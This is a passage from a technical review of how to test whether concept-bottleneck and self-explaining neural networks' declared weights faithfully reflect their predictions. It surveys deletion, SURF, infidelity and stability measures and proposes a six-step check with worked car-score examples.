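The paper also gives a lower bound on how much the attributes add to accuracy. For error rate ε and m classes, the bound is (H − 1)/log₂ m − ε. With ten classes, it can reach about 0.7 − ε. With two classes, H can't exceed one bit, so the bound is never above zero and doesn't guarantee any gain.

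In the paper's main example, the network predicts whether groups of households in Uganda are poor, using satellite images as context and 65 survey variables as attributes. It ended up using two linear models, one mostly for urban areas and one mostly for rural areas. The entropy of the class, which can be at most 1 bit, was 0.77 bits given the first model and 0.72 bits given the second. The authors consider this high enough to trust the explanations.

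Those entropies correspond to class splits of roughly 78 to 22 and 80 to 20. If the estimates match the real labels, someone who knew only which linear model the network had chosen could guess the class correctly 78% to 80% of the time. The full network's accuracy was 81.5% on 142 test cases, so applying the chosen model to the survey answers would have added only about two to five correct predictions. A logistic regression on the answers alone reached 75.7%, so they are informative, but the choice of model already seems to contain much of that information.

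The weights did prove useful on a hospital data set. Plots of the weights over time led the researchers to a variable that recorded whether the patient had died in the hospital. They removed it because it gave away the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

### Rules that the data contain

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) compares the Deep Concept Reasoner's logical rules with reference rules for three data sets. In the task of detecting whether exactly one of two concepts is present, the model found the right combinations. In the task of adding two handwritten digits, its rules for a sum of 17 were a 9 and an 8 in either order. Its accuracy on the addition task was 97.4%, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for systems given the rules in advance.

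This is some of the best evidence that a model with declared structure can learn the structure of its task. The error rates printed beside the rules, at most 0.02%, measure how often rounding a rule to true-or-false logic changes the model's prediction, not how often the rule is wrong.

In the third data set, the reference rule is doubtful. Each example has three hidden numbers, and the concepts record whether each number is positive. The label depends only on whether the sum of two of them is positive, so the remaining concept is irrelevant. Yet the reference rule for the positive class requires all three concepts, and the learned rule matches it. The match therefore isn't evidence that the model leaves out concepts that don't matter.

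The relevances in a correct rule can also differ from the slopes of the output. The model gives each concept a relevance between 0 and 1 and outputs the minimum truth value of the relevant concepts. If two concepts each have a relevance of 1 and their truth values are 1 and 0.6, the output is 0.6. Their slopes are 0 and 1, because only the lower truth value limits the output. The rule correctly includes both concepts, since both are necessary, while the gradient correctly shows which one would change the output now.

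*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* compares its reasoner's rules with LIME's explanations of XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees. It reports that the rules changed less than LIME's explanations when the input changed slightly, and that flipping concepts in order of relevance reduced the reasoner's confidence quickly, while LIME's ranking generally worked less well on XGBoost. Because both the model and the explanation method differ in these comparisons, they can't show whether LIME would have recovered the reasoner's rules.

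### Deletion on a curved head

*CLIP-QDA* (2023) tests several explanations on the same nonlinear concept head. The concept activations are similarity scores between an image and short phrases, computed by CLIP, a network trained on images and text. The head models the activations z in each class y as a normal distribution with mean μ_y and covariance matrix Σ_y. Apart from a constant, the class score is

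s_y(z) = −½ (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y)

This formula contains squares and products of concepts, so the slopes, −Σ_y⁻¹(z − μ_y), change with the input. The head therefore raises the same problem of inferring weights as a multilayer network, although it isn't one.

The model's own explanation is the smallest change in one concept, measured in standard deviations, that would change the predicted class. The paper compares this with LIME and SHAP by replacing up to nine concepts with their average values, in the order each method ranks them. The deletion score is the area under the resulting accuracy curve, relative to the original accuracy. A lower score means accuracy fell faster.

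| Ranking | Cats, dogs and cars, set 1 | Cats, dogs and cars, set 2 | PASCAL-Part, set 1 | PASCAL-Part, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.828 | 0.747 | 0.845 | 0.900 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.761 | 0.582 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.565 | 0.731 | 0.851 |
| SHAP | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.570 | 0.551 |

One of the two concept sets was designed for the task and the other consists of random words, but the paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which is which. SHAP did best in all four comparisons. It was also the slowest, taking about 85 times as long as the model's own explanation on the smaller data set and 3 times as long on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with labeled object parts.

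The model's own explanation ranked behind LIME in three of the four comparisons, but this doesn't make it unfaithful. It follows from an exact formula and measures how small a change in one concept would flip the prediction. The test instead moves concepts to their averages, which can have little effect even when a concept is close to a decision boundary. SHAP is much closer to the test because it measures contributions relative to values from the training images. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju found that an evaluation can favor a method because both change the inputs in the same way.

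LIME was also at a disadvantage. A sample explanation refers to a concept score being "below 13.79", which suggests that the software sorted the activations into bins, so the experiment does not test how well LIME estimates slopes. The paper did not compare the methods with the exact slopes, although the formula for the head provides them.

The paper also tested classifiers trained on data with a planted color bias, such as black cats and white cars, to see whether "black" and "white" were the two highest-ranked concepts. On average, LIME found 40% of these two concepts, SHAP 37%, the model's own explanation 27% and a random ranking 12%. This is useful evidence that post-hoc methods can expose a shortcut, but the test assumes that the classifiers relied on color because the data allowed it.

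### What a deletion test can distinguish

A deletion test mainly checks the order of the concepts, as it does for FaCT's contributions. Occlusion, Shapley values and insertion give different attributions for the car score at (1, 1), but all three rank the wheels first. They therefore produce the same deletion curve, in which the score falls from 5 to 0 and stays there. Only attributions that rank the windshield first, such as (2, 3), give a different curve, from 5 to 2 to 0.

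In their 2026 conference paper *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and may affect other concepts, and that deletion creates inputs unlike any the network has seen, where its behavior may be meaningless. In an earlier paper, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja report that deletion test scores depend on how the concepts are deleted. They add that unfamiliar inputs matter less when only a linear layer follows the concepts.

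Deletion tests still seem useful, since they measure exactly what happens when a concept moves to a stated baseline. But the objections rule out treating a deletion score as a general measure of faithfulness, especially for multilayer heads.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja propose to test whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the model's output. They study methods that search an ordinary image network for concepts and give each concept an importance for each class. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, multiplies each concept's activation by its importance and adds up the results:

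ŷ_i = Σ_k α_{i,k} · c_{i,k}

Here ŷ_i is the rebuilt score of class i, c_{i,k} is the activation of that class's k-th concept and α_{i,k} is its importance. The experiments compare the rebuilt scores with the real ones for every class. They also convert both sets of scores into probabilities and report half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

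Two older measures rebuild the network's hidden layer from the concepts and pass it through the rest of the network, without using the importance scores. One comes from ICE, a method that finds concepts by factorizing a matrix, and the other from ConceptSHAP. Kumar and Ahuja checked all three measures on a ResNet-50 image classifier with three explanations. The first was made of the network's own final-layer weights, the second had the same concepts but random importances, and the third was entirely random.

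| Measure | Network's own weights | Random importances | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The numbers are errors in the probabilities. ICE's measure doesn't detect that the importances are random, and ConceptSHAP's gives its best score to an explanation with no content. The check somewhat favors SURF, since the "perfect" explanation has the form that SURF assumes. It still exposes a serious fault in the older measures, because an evaluation of concept weights has to depend on those weights.

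The check also shows that matching the network's top class is weak evidence of faithfulness. With random importances, the rebuilt scores gave the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the images, even though the probabilities were almost completely wrong.

Kumar and Ahuja tested seven concept methods with five concepts per class. The best was a sparse autoencoder, with a probability error of 0.195, so about a fifth of the probability went to the wrong classes. The other methods' errors ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. CRAFT, a widely used method, had an error of 0.878 even though it agreed on the top class for 90.6% of the images. When estimating a person's age from a photograph, the autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average and another method, CDISCO, by 32.6 years.

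One suggested explanation for most methods' poor results is that they find each class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts then describe other images poorly, so the other classes' scores come out wrong. The problem is at least partly avoidable. Kumar and colleagues chose concepts to maximize faithfulness directly and cut the error by 30% or more compared with the best earlier method.

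This benchmark is only indirect evidence for multilayer heads and declared weights. It covers only a network's final linear layer, and Kumar and Ahuja say that the measure doesn't yet apply to earlier layers. To extend it, someone would have to decide whether the importances may change with the input. Fixed importances of 3.5 and 1.5 give the correct car score at (1, 1) and (0, 0), but a score that is 1.5 too high at (1, 0) and (0, 1). This error reflects the curvature of the head. If the importances may change, any complete list of contributions rebuilds the score perfectly, so the test can't be used to distinguish (5, 0) from (3.5, 1.5).

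A self-explaining network needs faithfulness checks because its declared weights can reproduce the score and still misstate how the score changes with each concept. Kumar and Ahuja's claim that models with built-in explanations don't need these checks is therefore too broad, though it is true of a linear bottleneck with fixed weights.

### Right weights on the wrong concepts

All the tests so far assume that concept activations mean what their labels suggest. If they don't, a weight can describe the head perfectly and still mislead a reader. The best-known cause is leakage, in which an activation carries information beyond its label. Suppose the wheels activation is 0.95 for cars photographed on roads and 0.85 for cars in showrooms, although the wheels are equally visible. With a slope of 5, the car score differs by 0.5. The slope is correct, but the reader will attribute the difference to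 the wheels when it comes from the background.

Leaked information is carried in the activations themselves, not through a sidechannel like the one Debot and Marra measured. An ordinary bottleneck with fixed weights can therefore leak, and tests of the head alone will not detect it.

A post-hoc concept bottleneck freezes a trained network and adds a layer that converts its hidden values into concept activations, followed by a new head. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random combinations of the hidden values. As the number of random combinations grew, accuracy approached that of the original network, and bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

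Enough random combinations of the hidden values preserve the information in the hidden layer, so the head can recover it. For example, suppose the hidden values are a₁ and a₂, and someone labels a₁ + a₂ "wheels" and a₁ − a₂ "windshield". If the original score is 4a₁, a linear head that gives a weight of 2 to each reproduces it exactly. Every faithfulness test of the head will confirm those weights, but the reader learns nothing from them about wheels or windshields.

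To test the concepts separately, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of single objects with known shapes, colors and textures. They trained the concept layer on labels from several sources, then compared a learned head with a fixed head that applies the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be right about 3% of the time.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, learned head | Class accuracy, correct rule |
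|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% of them flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, a vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned head solves the task almost perfectly in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. The correct rule fails when the activations don't represent the concepts they are named after. A large gap between the last two columns therefore suggests that the learned head uses the activations for something other than their stated meaning. Concept accuracy can also be misleading, because most concepts are absent from any single image and a labeler that misses many of those present can still be right most of the time. Grounding DINO, for example,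 often failed to detect the shapes and textures.

Schmalwasser and colleagues use "faithful" for concepts that match their labels, not for weights that match the head, and they point out that a concept can be unfaithful without any leakage. They trace the problem to two causes:

- **Different images.** If the images used to learn the concepts look unlike those of the task, the concept layer may not transfer. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart, and its success correlated above 0.9 with the concept errors across their four artificial data sets. This check requires no concept labels for the task.
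- **Systematic label errors.** Random errors average out, as the row with flipped labels shows. Errors that follow a pattern do not, such as labeling a boat wherever there is water.

The average correlation between label errors and the network's hidden values, used as a measure of systematic errors, is not a very convincing guide to which labels to use. Grounding DINO ranked first because it had the lowest correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Yet the correct rule reached only 4% accuracy with Grounding DINO's concepts, compared with 78% with DINOv3's.

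## How can a set of weights be checked against the linear ideal?

In the linear ideal, the weights equal the slopes of the score and barely change around the input. Anyone who can run and differentiate a head can check both conditions. The six steps below start with the attribution software, and the last covers a problem that only declared weights can have.

| Step | What it needs | Suits slopes? | Suits contributions? | Origin |
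|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover known weights | A linear head with chosen weights | Yes | Yes | Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju; version for declared weights derived here |
| 2. Compare with the gradient | One backward pass through the head | Yes | No | Standard distances; use on concept weights derived here |
| 3. Completeness gap | Scores at the input and the baseline | Only as a measure of curvature | Yes | Kůr and colleagues |
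| 4. Predict concept changes | About a hundred runs of the head | Small changes | The full change to the baseline | Yeh and colleagues; halving the step derived here |
| 5. Local variation | Weights at nearby inputs | Yes | No | Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola; reference value derived here |
| 6. Drift outside the concepts | Jacobian of the concepts | Declared weights only | No | Derived here |

"Derived here" marks what follows from the algebra of the linear ideal and not from a published protocol.

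The car score 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂ at (1, 1) gives three lists to check: the slopes (5, 3), the declared weights (5, 0) and the contributions (3.5, 1.5). The contributions can also be read as weights because both activations are 1 and the baseline is zero.

None of the steps tests whether each activation corresponds to the concept it is named after. Checking this requires a separate audit, such as the one Mollapour and colleagues carried out on retinal photographs.

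### Step 1: recover weights that are already known

One can check an attribution method by replacing the head with a linear one whose weights w_j are known, then running the method on it. A slope method should return w_j, and a contribution method should return w_j(c_j − c⁰_j).

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju call this model recovery and describe it as a sanity check. They tested a linear regression of life expectancy at 100 random test points and confirmed the split described earlier between methods that return weights and those that return weights times inputs. Methods such as LIME and integrated gradients return the products because they fit a linear function of the switch or scaling factor that alters the input, rather than of the altered input. For integrated gradients, fitting a function of the altered input instead removes the multiplication and leaves the averaged slope.

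The activations in this test should differ from 1, because at (1, 1) a linear head's slopes and contributions are identical. The car-and-plant model works well because its slopes are (2, −1) and its contributions are (1.8, −0.2). If the software returns (0.26, −0.26), it is explaining the probability instead of the logit. If it rescales the two weights by different factors, as LIME did for 10x₁ − 10x₂, it is probably sorting activations into bins. If the results change from run to run, it is using too few samples.

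A self-explaining network has no separate attribution method, but we can test its declared weights by training it on scores from a known linear rule and comparing its weights with the rule's. Reproducing the scores isn't enough, since many lists of weights do that. If the concepts are the raw inputs, the network has learned the rule, and the drift penalty reaches zero, the declared weights must equal the rule's. If they differ, the penalty was too weak or training stopped too early.

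A method that passes can still go wrong on a curved head, so the remaining steps use the real one.

### Step 2: compare the weights with the gradient

Two numbers summarize the match between a list of weights w and the gradient ∇s:

relative distance = ‖w − ∇s‖ / ‖∇s‖

cosine = (w · ∇s) / (‖w‖ ‖∇s‖)

One backward pass through the head gives the gradient for an ordinary bottleneck. When the declared weights also depend on the image, the joint version of *Concept Gradient* gives the gradient instead.

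| Weights at (1, 1) | Relative distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes (5, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Declared (5, 0) | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Contributions (3.5, 1.5) | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Equal weights (2.5, 2.5) | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The declared weights have a cosine of 0.86, but the equal weights in the last row do better on both measures. The black box described earlier produces equal weights from a finished score, without any information about the concepts. When all slopes are positive, almost any list of positive weights has a high cosine, so the result for equal weights is a useful minimum to beat.

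The vector of contributions has nearly the right direction, but its length is about a third too small. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) makes the same distinction for vectors of concept effects, using cosine distance for direction, the difference in length for size, and Euclidean distance for both. *LIBERTy* averages the three into one error. For checking weights, it is better to keep them separate, because the average hides whether the direction or the size is wrong, and because the length difference and Euclidean distance grow with the units of the score while cosine distance does not.

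The concepts' units also affect the comparison. If one activation is a logit between −5 and 5 and another is a probability, the probability's slope can dominate just because its unit is larger. Multiplying each weight and slope by the typical spread of its concept corrects this.

Neither measure is defined when the gradient is zero, as in the saturated score where either concept is enough. The length of w then has to serve as the error. Contributions of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly fail this check because they describe the score's rise from the baseline, not its slope at the input.

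### Step 3: measure the completeness gap

gap = s(c) − s(c⁰) − Σ_j w_j (c_j − c⁰_j)

With a baseline of zero, the gap is 0 for (5, 0) and (3.5, 1.5), and 5 − 8 = −3 for the slopes.

For contributions, a gap means there is an error to find. The integral may use too few steps, as when 20 steps gave a total of 5.15, or the software may be using a different baseline or output than intended. DeepLIFT also leaves a gap when a head multiplies activations.

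For slopes, the gap is the constant in the Taylor expansion. A nonzero gap means the score is nonlinear between the input and the baseline, so the slopes can be correct but still unsuitable for dividing up the whole score. For a self-explaining network that adds up the products of its weights and activations, the gap from zero activations is always zero, so this step can't reveal anything about its weights.

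In a plain average over many inputs, gaps of −3 and +3 would cancel. Kůr and colleagues avoid this by using the root mean square. Dividing the result by the typical change from the baseline makes it comparable across models. In the car example, the gap is 60% of that change.

### Step 4: predict what happens when concepts change

If a list of weights describes the head near the input, it should predict the effect of a small change Δ in the activations:

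error(Δ) = |s(c + Δ) − s(c) − Σ_j w_j Δ_j|

If both activations change by t, the car score changes by exactly 8t + 3t². The slopes predict 8t, and the other two lists both predict 5t because the entries in each add up to 5.

| Change in both activations | True change in score | Slopes: prediction | Slopes: error | (5, 0) and (3.5, 1.5): prediction | (5, 0) and (3.5, 1.5): error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
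| +0.1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| +0.05 | 0.4075 | 0.40 | 0.0075 | 0.25 | 0.1575 |
| −0.5 | −3.25 | −4.00 | 0.75 | −2.50 | 0.75 |
| −1 | −5.00 | −8.00 | 3.00 | −5.00 | 0 |

Halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the slopes' error by four and the other lists' error by about two. The slopes' error is 3t², which shrinks with the square of the step. The others' error is 3t + 3t², which shrinks roughly in proportion to the step when the step is small. How fast the error shrinks is more informative than how large it is at any one step. If it falls by a factor of four, the slopes are correct, and a large error only means that the head is strongly curved. Even a small error indicates slightly wrong weights if it falls by a factor of two.

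(An activation can rise above 1 only if it isn't a probability. For probabilities, lowering both by 0.1 gives errors of 0.03 and 0.27.)

The steps should not be too small. Near a score of 5, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so rounding hides the slopes' error when the steps are much smaller than 0.001.

The direction of the step also matters. Changing both activations equally can't separate (5, 0) from (3.5, 1.5), and changing only the wheels reveals no error in (5, 0). Raising only the windshield by 0.1 does reveal one, because the score rises by 0.3 while the declared weights predict no change. With ten concepts, testing ten single changes and 45 paired changes at two sizes each takes 110 runs of the head. The paired changes are needed to detect curvature because the car score is linear in each concept alone.

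For large changes, the ranking reverses. All three lists have the same error when both activations are halved, and the contributions predict better for larger reductions. They are exact for the full step to the baseline. As with corrections made by hand, this doesn't extend to removing one concept, because the contributions can understate its effect.

Published benchmarks for language models already test explanations with large changes. *CEBaB* (2022) scores an explanation by the average distance between the concept effects it predicts and those observed when a concept in a text changes. *LIBERTy* adds order-faithfulness, which measures whether an explanation ranks the effects of two concept changes correctly. All three lists pass that test for the car, because removing the wheels lowers the car score more than removing the windshield, and all three give the wheels more weight. These benchmarks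 rerun the whole model on the changed text, so their errors include any effect of the change on other concepts. Changing the activations directly avoids this and tests the head alone.

### Infidelity, and how the choice of changes picks the winner

Yeh and colleagues turn such predictions into one number, the infidelity of a list of weights:

INFD(w) = E[(Σ_j I_j w_j − (s(c) − s(c − I)))²]

Here I is a random change that we subtract from the activations, and E is the average over such changes. A lower value is better. The list with the lowest infidelity is the solution of a least-squares regression without an intercept:

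w* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (s(c) − s(c − I))]

The formula requires changes that vary enough to make the matrix invertible.

The user of the measure chooses the distribution of I, and the result depends largely on that choice. The table gives the infidelity of the three lists for the car score.

| Changes | Slopes (5, 3) | Contributions (3.5, 1.5) | Declared (5, 0) | Best possible list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
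| Independent normal noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.046 | 0.091 | (5, 3) |
| Remove one concept, chosen at random | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | (5, 3) |
| Remove both concepts | 9 | 0 | 0 | Any list that adds up to 5 |
| Each of these three removals equally often | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | (4, 2) |

Small noise favors slopes, and a full step to the baseline favors contributions. When single and joint removals are mixed, the best list is neither. Besides the results for vanishing changes and for the full step, described earlier, Yeh and colleagues prove that removing single features leads to occlusion and that the weighting of on/off combinations that KernelSHAP uses leads to Shapley values. (For removals, these are the weights after multiplication by the activations.)

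Their experiments follow the same pattern. When they removed square patches from images of handwritten digits, the explanation optimized for those changes had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for integrated gradients. When they used SHAP's distribution of changes, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They acknowledge that an explanation optimized for a measure will do well on it, and they advise comparing slopes and contributions separately.

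In a small user study, 16 people saw explanations of models that relied either on a picture or on the caption beside it. They identified the correct half 88% of the time with the explanation optimized for infidelity and 47% to 53% with the others. The changes in that experiment removed either the left or the right half of the image, and participants had to choose between those same halves. The study therefore supports choosing changes to match the question, but it provides little evidence about infidelity with other changes.

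Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, generalize the point by describing each measure by three choices: which inputs to compare, what counts as a good response, and how to combine the results. They show that infidelity can reverse the ranking given by comprehensiveness, which measures how far the score falls when the features ranked highest are removed. The same reversal occurs with the car score. Infidelity ranks (2, 3) above (5, 3) when both concepts are removed. Comprehensiveness for the top concept ranks (5, 3) higher, because its top concept is the wheels, and removing them lowers the score by 5, while removing the windshield, the top concept under (2, 3), lowers it by only 3.

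In their view, the use of an explanation has to justify these choices. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must state the principal reasons for denying credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values measured from an approved reference profile. That use requires contributions, because it concerns the whole distance between the applicant and the reference. A radiologist who wants to know whether a slightly milder bone spur would change the grade needs slopes. In either case, a published infidelity score is hard to interpret without the distribution of changes, and Sarpong and Commey include that distribution in their reporting checklist.

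### Step 5: measure how fast the weights change

Weights can equal the slopes at one input and be useless a short distance away. The stability estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measures this:

L̂(x) = largest value of ‖w(x) − w(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ over inputs x′ within distance ε of x

The estimate is the largest value a search finds, so it can be too low but not too high. If inputs are discrete or can't change freely, the paper compares x only with real examples within distance ε. That version is easy to compute but weaker, because the neighbor that gives the largest value may not be in the data.

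*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) notes that the estimate has no ideal value and that lower means more robust. It also describes the numerator as the change in the model's predicted probability. That would measure how steep the model is, so anyone who reuses the formula should check that the numerator compares weights.

The variation of the true slopes can serve as the missing reference value. For the car score, it is 3. The declared weights 2 + 3c₂ and 0 have the same variation, so they pass even though the windshield's slope is wrong. Integrated gradients from zero, read as the weights 2 + 1.5c₂ and 1.5c₁, has a value of 1.5 because averaging along the path removes half of the variation. A value well below the reference means that a method smooths the slopes, and a value well above it usually means noise.

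*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) found that LIME and SHAP gave fairly stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between some neighboring inputs. Part of that variation may be real, since a network's slopes change with the input. Only a comparison with the slopes can separate the real variation from sampling noise.

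The estimate also gives the distance within which the weights can be trusted. For the car, 10% of the gradient's length is 0.58. If an error of that size is acceptable, the slopes remain usable within a distance of 0.58/3 ≈ 0.19.

The ratio can be infinite for declared weights, as it is for the two car photographs with identical activations but different weights. The last step measures the cause directly.

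### Step 6: find the drift that no concept change can produce

The projection in *Concept Gradient* discards the part of the weight drift d that lies in directions where, at least for small steps, no concept changes. With J_h⁺ again for the pseudo-inverse of the concepts' Jacobian, the share of this remainder is

outside share = ‖d − d J_h⁺ J_h‖² / ‖d‖²

Suppose the inputs are the two concepts and the background brightness b, all equal to 1, and the declared weights are 2 + 2c₂ + b and 0. The drift is (0, 2, 1). Only the last entry comes from the background, so the outside share is 1/5. The true concept slopes are 5 and 2, but the declared weights equal 5 and 0, so they miss the windshield's slope. They also depend on the background.

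If the weights depend only on the concept activations, the share is zero in every direction and at every layer. A drift vector pointing in a random direction would have a share of almost 100%, because ten concepts span only ten of the 262,144 dimensions of an x-ray from the knee data. A low share is therefore strong evidence that the concepts control the weights. When the share is high, the length of the remainder should also be checked, because it may be too small to affect any prediction. If the drift is zero, the share is undefined.

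The computation takes one backward pass for each concept and one for the score, or 11 for ten concepts. When two concept gradients are nearly parallel, software may treat them as one direction and count some legitimate drift as outside the span of the concept gradients. The share, like the concept slopes, depends on the layer where we measure input changes, so results for two models are comparable only if both are measured at the same kind of layer.

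### ReLU kinks and concepts that are only on or off

A ReLU head is linear between its kinks, so the errors in step 4 follow a different pattern. For the ReLU version of the car score, 2c₁ + 3·ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), the slopes at (1, 1) exactly predict the effect of lowering both activations until each has fallen by 0.5. The unit then switches off, and the error grows in proportion to the distance beyond the kink. It is 0.6 when both have fallen by 0.6, and 3 when both reach zero.

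It is best to first compute the distance to the nearest kink, using the formula from Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. This distance is 0.71 at (1, 1) but only 0.007 at (0.51, 0.50). Steps shorter than this distance test whether the slopes are right, and longer steps test how much the kink matters. If the kink is closer than any change of practical interest, no single list of slopes is adequate, and it is more honest to report the slopes on both sides, which here are (5, 3) and (2, 0).

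Kinks also make the stability estimate unbounded, because two inputs on either side of a kink can be arbitrarily close while their slopes differ by a fixed amount. Yeh and colleagues therefore use max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a given distance, without dividing by that distance. For the ReLU car head at (1, 1), max-sensitivity is 0 for distances below 0.71 and 4.24 for larger ones. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score on both measures.

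The usual remedy for kinks is to average slopes over noisy copies of the input. On handwritten digits, averaging lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But that infidelity test moved the input in large steps toward a noisy baseline, so the lower infidelity doesn't show that averaging brings weights closer to the slopes at the input.

Small changes make no sense for a concept that is always 0 or 1. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju call methods based on continuous noise invalid for binary inputs, and the earlier comparison shows why. At (1, 1), the windshield's slope is twice as large in 2c₁ + 3c₁c₂² as in the car score, but this difference can't affect any prediction when the concepts are only 0 or 1.

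For such concepts, we can replace each slope with the score when the concept is on minus the score when it is off. We derive this adaptation here. In step 2, these differences replace the gradient; at (1, 1), they are 5 and 3. In step 4, we flip one concept at a time instead of making small changes, and flip two together to detect interactions. In step 5, the neighbors are inputs that differ in one concept. Removing the windshield changes the differences from 5 and 3 to 2 and 3, so a single flip changes the first difference by 3.

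The reverse mistake is to test a continuous concept only at its extremes. If the score is sin(πc), switching the concept from 1 to 0 doesn't change the score, even though the slope at 1 is about −3.14. Graded concepts, such as a bone spur scored in whole grades, fall between binary and continuous ones. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju find that none of the eight methods they study suits such discrete inputs. The natural test is to move the concept up or down one grade at a time.

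### What a failed check means for correcting a model

People often inspect weights because they want to change them. If a model relies on a concept it should ignore, such as a scanner artifact in an x-ray, a developer can add a training penalty on that concept's weight. Bontempelli and colleagues explain that penalizing the weight of "concept number 3" doesn't work while the model is still learning its concepts, because concept 3 may come to mean something else and the model can learn the unwanted concept again under another number.

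Their aggregation loss keeps a memory M of the concepts that a user has marked as irrelevant to a decision, and penalizes the weight of every current concept that resembles one of them:

ℓ = Σ_{c ∈ M} Σ_j w_j(x)² · κ(c, c_j)

The similarity κ lies between 0 and 1. The paper proposes the loss without experiments, so its practical effect is unknown.

The loss relies on a small weight meaning a small influence. Suppose a user rules out the windshield, and κ is 1 for the windshield and 0 for the wheels. The loss at (1, 1) is then 9 if w contains the slopes, 2.25 if it contains the contributions and 0 if it contains the declared weights (5, 0). In the last case, the windshield still affects the score, but the loss does nothing to correct this during training.

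The loss can even produce this situation. A self-explaining network that starts with the weights 2 and 3c₁ has a loss of 9. Changing them to 2 + 3c₂ and 0 brings the loss to zero and leaves the score the same for every input. The explanation no longer includes the windshield, but the model uses it as much as before. The penalty on weight drift doesn't prevent this change, because it is 3 at (1, 1) both before and after.

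If step 2 fails, the developer should therefore penalize the slope ∂s/∂c_j instead of the declared weight, a substitution derived here. For the car score, the windshield's slope is 3c₁, and reducing it requires changing the interaction itself, not just rewriting the weights. But a slope penalty misses concepts whose effect has saturated, such as a windshield that would be enough for the full score on its own but appears together with wheels. If step 4 shows large errors for large changes, the penalty should also include the effect of switching the concept off.

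A high outside share in step 6 is harder to repair. The network that computes the weights may be detecting the windshield in the pixels, and a loss that covers only the listed concepts can't correct this. Giving that network only the concept activations as input would keep it from using the pixels directly, but would probably reduce accuracy.

The similarity measure can also lead to penalizing the wrong concept. One version counts how often two concepts are active together. If half of the training photographs show both wheels and a windshield and the other half show neither, the windshield is as similar to the wheels as to itself by this measure, so banning the windshield penalizes the wheels just as strongly. Bontempelli and colleagues recognize the problem, using wheels and license plates as their example, and suggest comparing where in the image the concepts activate.

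Evidence from text classifiers suggests checking any such correction with a measure not used in training. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied penalties that push a classifier's attributions toward words that people consider relevant. They found that the link between these penalties and the classifier's reliance on such words "has been overstated", and that greater reliance did not seem to cause the better results on unfamiliar data. For a concept model, a suitable test is to switch off the banned concept, let the model recompute its weights and see whether the score changes. If the weights also depend on the image, the developer has to remove the concept from the image itself.
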